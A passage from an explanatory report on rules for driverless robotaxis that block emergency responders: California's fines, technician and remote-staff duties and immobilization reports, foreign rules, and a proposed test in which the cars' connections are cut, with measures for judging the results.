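| Blocking an emergency operation | $10,000 per vehicle | Up to $10,000 per vehicle, if it lasts over 30 minutes after an official requests a technician |

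Companies had objected that technicians could not reach every scene in ten minutes, because some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits and the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. The highway distances are a good reason for different limits in the city and the desert. The commute time is a weak objection, because a company can station crews around a city, as fire departments do. California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* describes a compromise that would have required technicians to arrive within 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. The final law drops both limits and requires the DMV to adopt guidelines by July 2028 that take account of location, traffic and the type of incident.

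For commercial vehicles without manual controls, the law requires remote staff rather than an emergency steering wheel. The staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral so that responders can move it, make it move as responders direct, or turn it off. Because the law joins these abilities with "or", it is unclear whether staff need all three. Each normally requires a connection to the vehicle. If the vehicle still can't be moved, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow truck.

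*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that companies will face penalties when their cars still block responders more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. If a car blocks a fire engine at 8:00, an official asks for a technician at 8:10 and the road is clear at 8:35, the company avoids this penalty because only 25 of the 35 minutes count. It also avoids the penalty if police officers move the car themselves within the 30 minutes. Companies that fail to dispatch technicians as required face a separate penalty of up to $5,000.

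The law only partly covers lost connections. Companies must secure enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, but they calculate that number themselves. Remote staff don't have to respond immediately if a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control has cut off the car. The duty to send a technician has no such exception, although a court can consider circumstances beyond the company's control when setting a penalty. An offline car can't report that it is stuck, so the company may not find out until somebody calls.

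When a shared fault disables many cars, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the cars are and what state they are in. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars it can't recover remotely. This would apply to an outage like the one in Wuhan, though the company might have only the cars' last known positions.

### Duties outside the United States

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles set conditions for restarting a stopped car, but leave traffic law and local transport services to member states. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires each driverless car to have a "technical supervisor" who oversees it from a distance. When the car enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take the measures needed to keep traffic safe. The Act sets no time limit for clearing the road. A supervisor who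 has lost contact with the car can still send a crew or call the police.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates licences for companies whose vehicles travel with nobody in charge on board. The licensed company is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations.

China's Road Traffic Safety Law requires the driver of a broken-down vehicle to switch on the hazard lights and move it out of the way, but an empty robotaxi has no driver. The transport ministry's 2023 trial guidelines require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis, the same ratio that California considered and dropped.

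The German and British duties make clear that the company has to respond, but none of these rules sets a limit in minutes for getting a stranded car out of the lane.

### California's immobilization reports

Reliable figures would help settle how much work responders do, and California has begun to require some. The duty to report immobilizations begins 120 days after the state's new rules take effect, which is 26 August if counted from 28 April 2026, when the California DMV announced their approval. Each report is due by the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month, so the first report on a full month, September, was due on 15 October.

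For each immobilization, the California DMV requires the time, the vehicle's identification number, the speed limit and the location to within about 11 metres. Companies must also state what they tried before somebody moved the car by hand, and whether it:

- blocked an emergency vehicle, or a police or fire station
- interfered with the scene of an active emergency
- stopped on railway tracks
- was one of several of the company's cars stuck within 50 metres of each other

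The last item would show how often robotaxis trap one another, as they did near the Presidio.

The reports have no field for the cause. A separate report on system failures does record causes, including "loss of communication", but only when a test driver in the car took over. California will therefore not learn whether a lost connection stranded an empty car.

The reports also give incomplete information about how long a stop lasted. Companies report the minutes until a person at the scene or a remote driver drove the car, which doesn't clearly cover a car that is towed away. They don't have to report how long responders spent dealing with the car or whether its connection was working. On a strict reading of the definition, the reports would have covered only about 60 of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout, because the other cars drove on by themselves.

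The requirement applies to companies with a driverless testing permit. Commercial services need a deployment permit, which comes under a separate part of the rules, so the testing reports alone can't show how often paying passengers get stranded. The section on these reports also doesn't require the DMV to publish them. Starting in 2028, SB 1246 will require quarterly statistics for each manufacturer, based on records that include technicians' response times. For now, the most detailed public figures come from individual events such as the blackout.

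Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours if it finds a problem that doesn't justify suspending the permit.

### A test with the connections cut

Incident reports record what went wrong, but they can't show whether a procedure would work in conditions that haven't occurred. In a post published by Stanford CIS, Smith describes a proposal, made with Matt Wansley, for emergency planning that covers lost communications and situations that overwhelm remote assistants and retrieval crews.

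California already requires companies to describe in their safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, how they test their incident response plans. The examples in the rules are simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency. A tabletop exercise can help staff work out who should call whom, but it may not reveal that a hood won't open or that an officer can't find the brake release.

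A practical test would put a real vehicle on a closed street and disable its ways of getting help one at a time. The following design is an example.

| Condition | What the testers disable | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | How long the standard procedure takes |
| No data link | The car's mobile connection | Whether anyone can release the car without the company's servers |
| No voice line | The intercom and the company's phone line | Whether the printed instructions are enough |
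| No link or voice line | Both of the above | What people at the scene can do alone |
| No power | All of the car's batteries | Whether the labels, doors and brake release still work |
| Overload | Nothing, but many cars need help at once | Whether the company has enough staff and crews |

The tests should include two groups. Untrained people would try to identify the vehicle, contact the company, warn the vehicle and stop it. Police and fire crews would do the same and then move it. Some of the crews should have trained a year before the test, because few responders will meet a stranded robotaxi the week after a course. Each person should be tested under only one condition, since anyone who has found the door release once will find it faster the second time.

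The testers would record the time at which each participant identifies the vehicle, reaches the company, confirms that the car won't move, gets control and clears the lane. If the total is ten minutes and the officer spends seven of them waiting for permission, a better door handle will save little time. The company's crew should start from its usual base, without knowing the time of the test in advance, so that the result includes delays from traffic.

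Testers could run the overload test without hundreds of cars by sending simulated requests to the operations centre while dispatchers call the emergency line. A city could also call the line at random times throughout the year to check the 30-second rule, at almost no cost.

### What to measure

The main measure should be the time from when the car stops until the lane is clear. Counting from the first phone call would leave out the time people spend working out whom to call.

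Averages can be misleading, so the results should also include the average for the slowest tenth of cases. Suppose one procedure clears 19 cars in three minutes each but takes an hour for the twentieth, and another takes six minutes for every car. Their averages are almost the same:

| Procedure | Average | Average of the slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 19 cars in 3 minutes, one in 60 | 5.9 minutes | 31.5 minutes |
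| 20 cars in 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

A fire chief would probably prefer the second procedure, because a one-hour blockage can delay several emergency crews. If participants give up on a car, the testers should count it as taking the trial's full time limit, because leaving it out would make the worst procedures look fast.

The third measure is the share of cars that people clear with no data link, calculated separately for each type of vehicle. Measuring this takes more trials than a typical demonstration includes. If all 30 attempts succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 successes in a row to lower that limit to 1%.

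Testers should also count dangerous mistakes, such as walking in front of a car whose driving system is on, or releasing the brakes on a slope without chocks. An independent safety operator would need a separate way to stop the vehicle during these trials. A procedure should fail the test if it leads one person in 20 to stand in front of a car that is about to move, even if it clears the road in two minutes.
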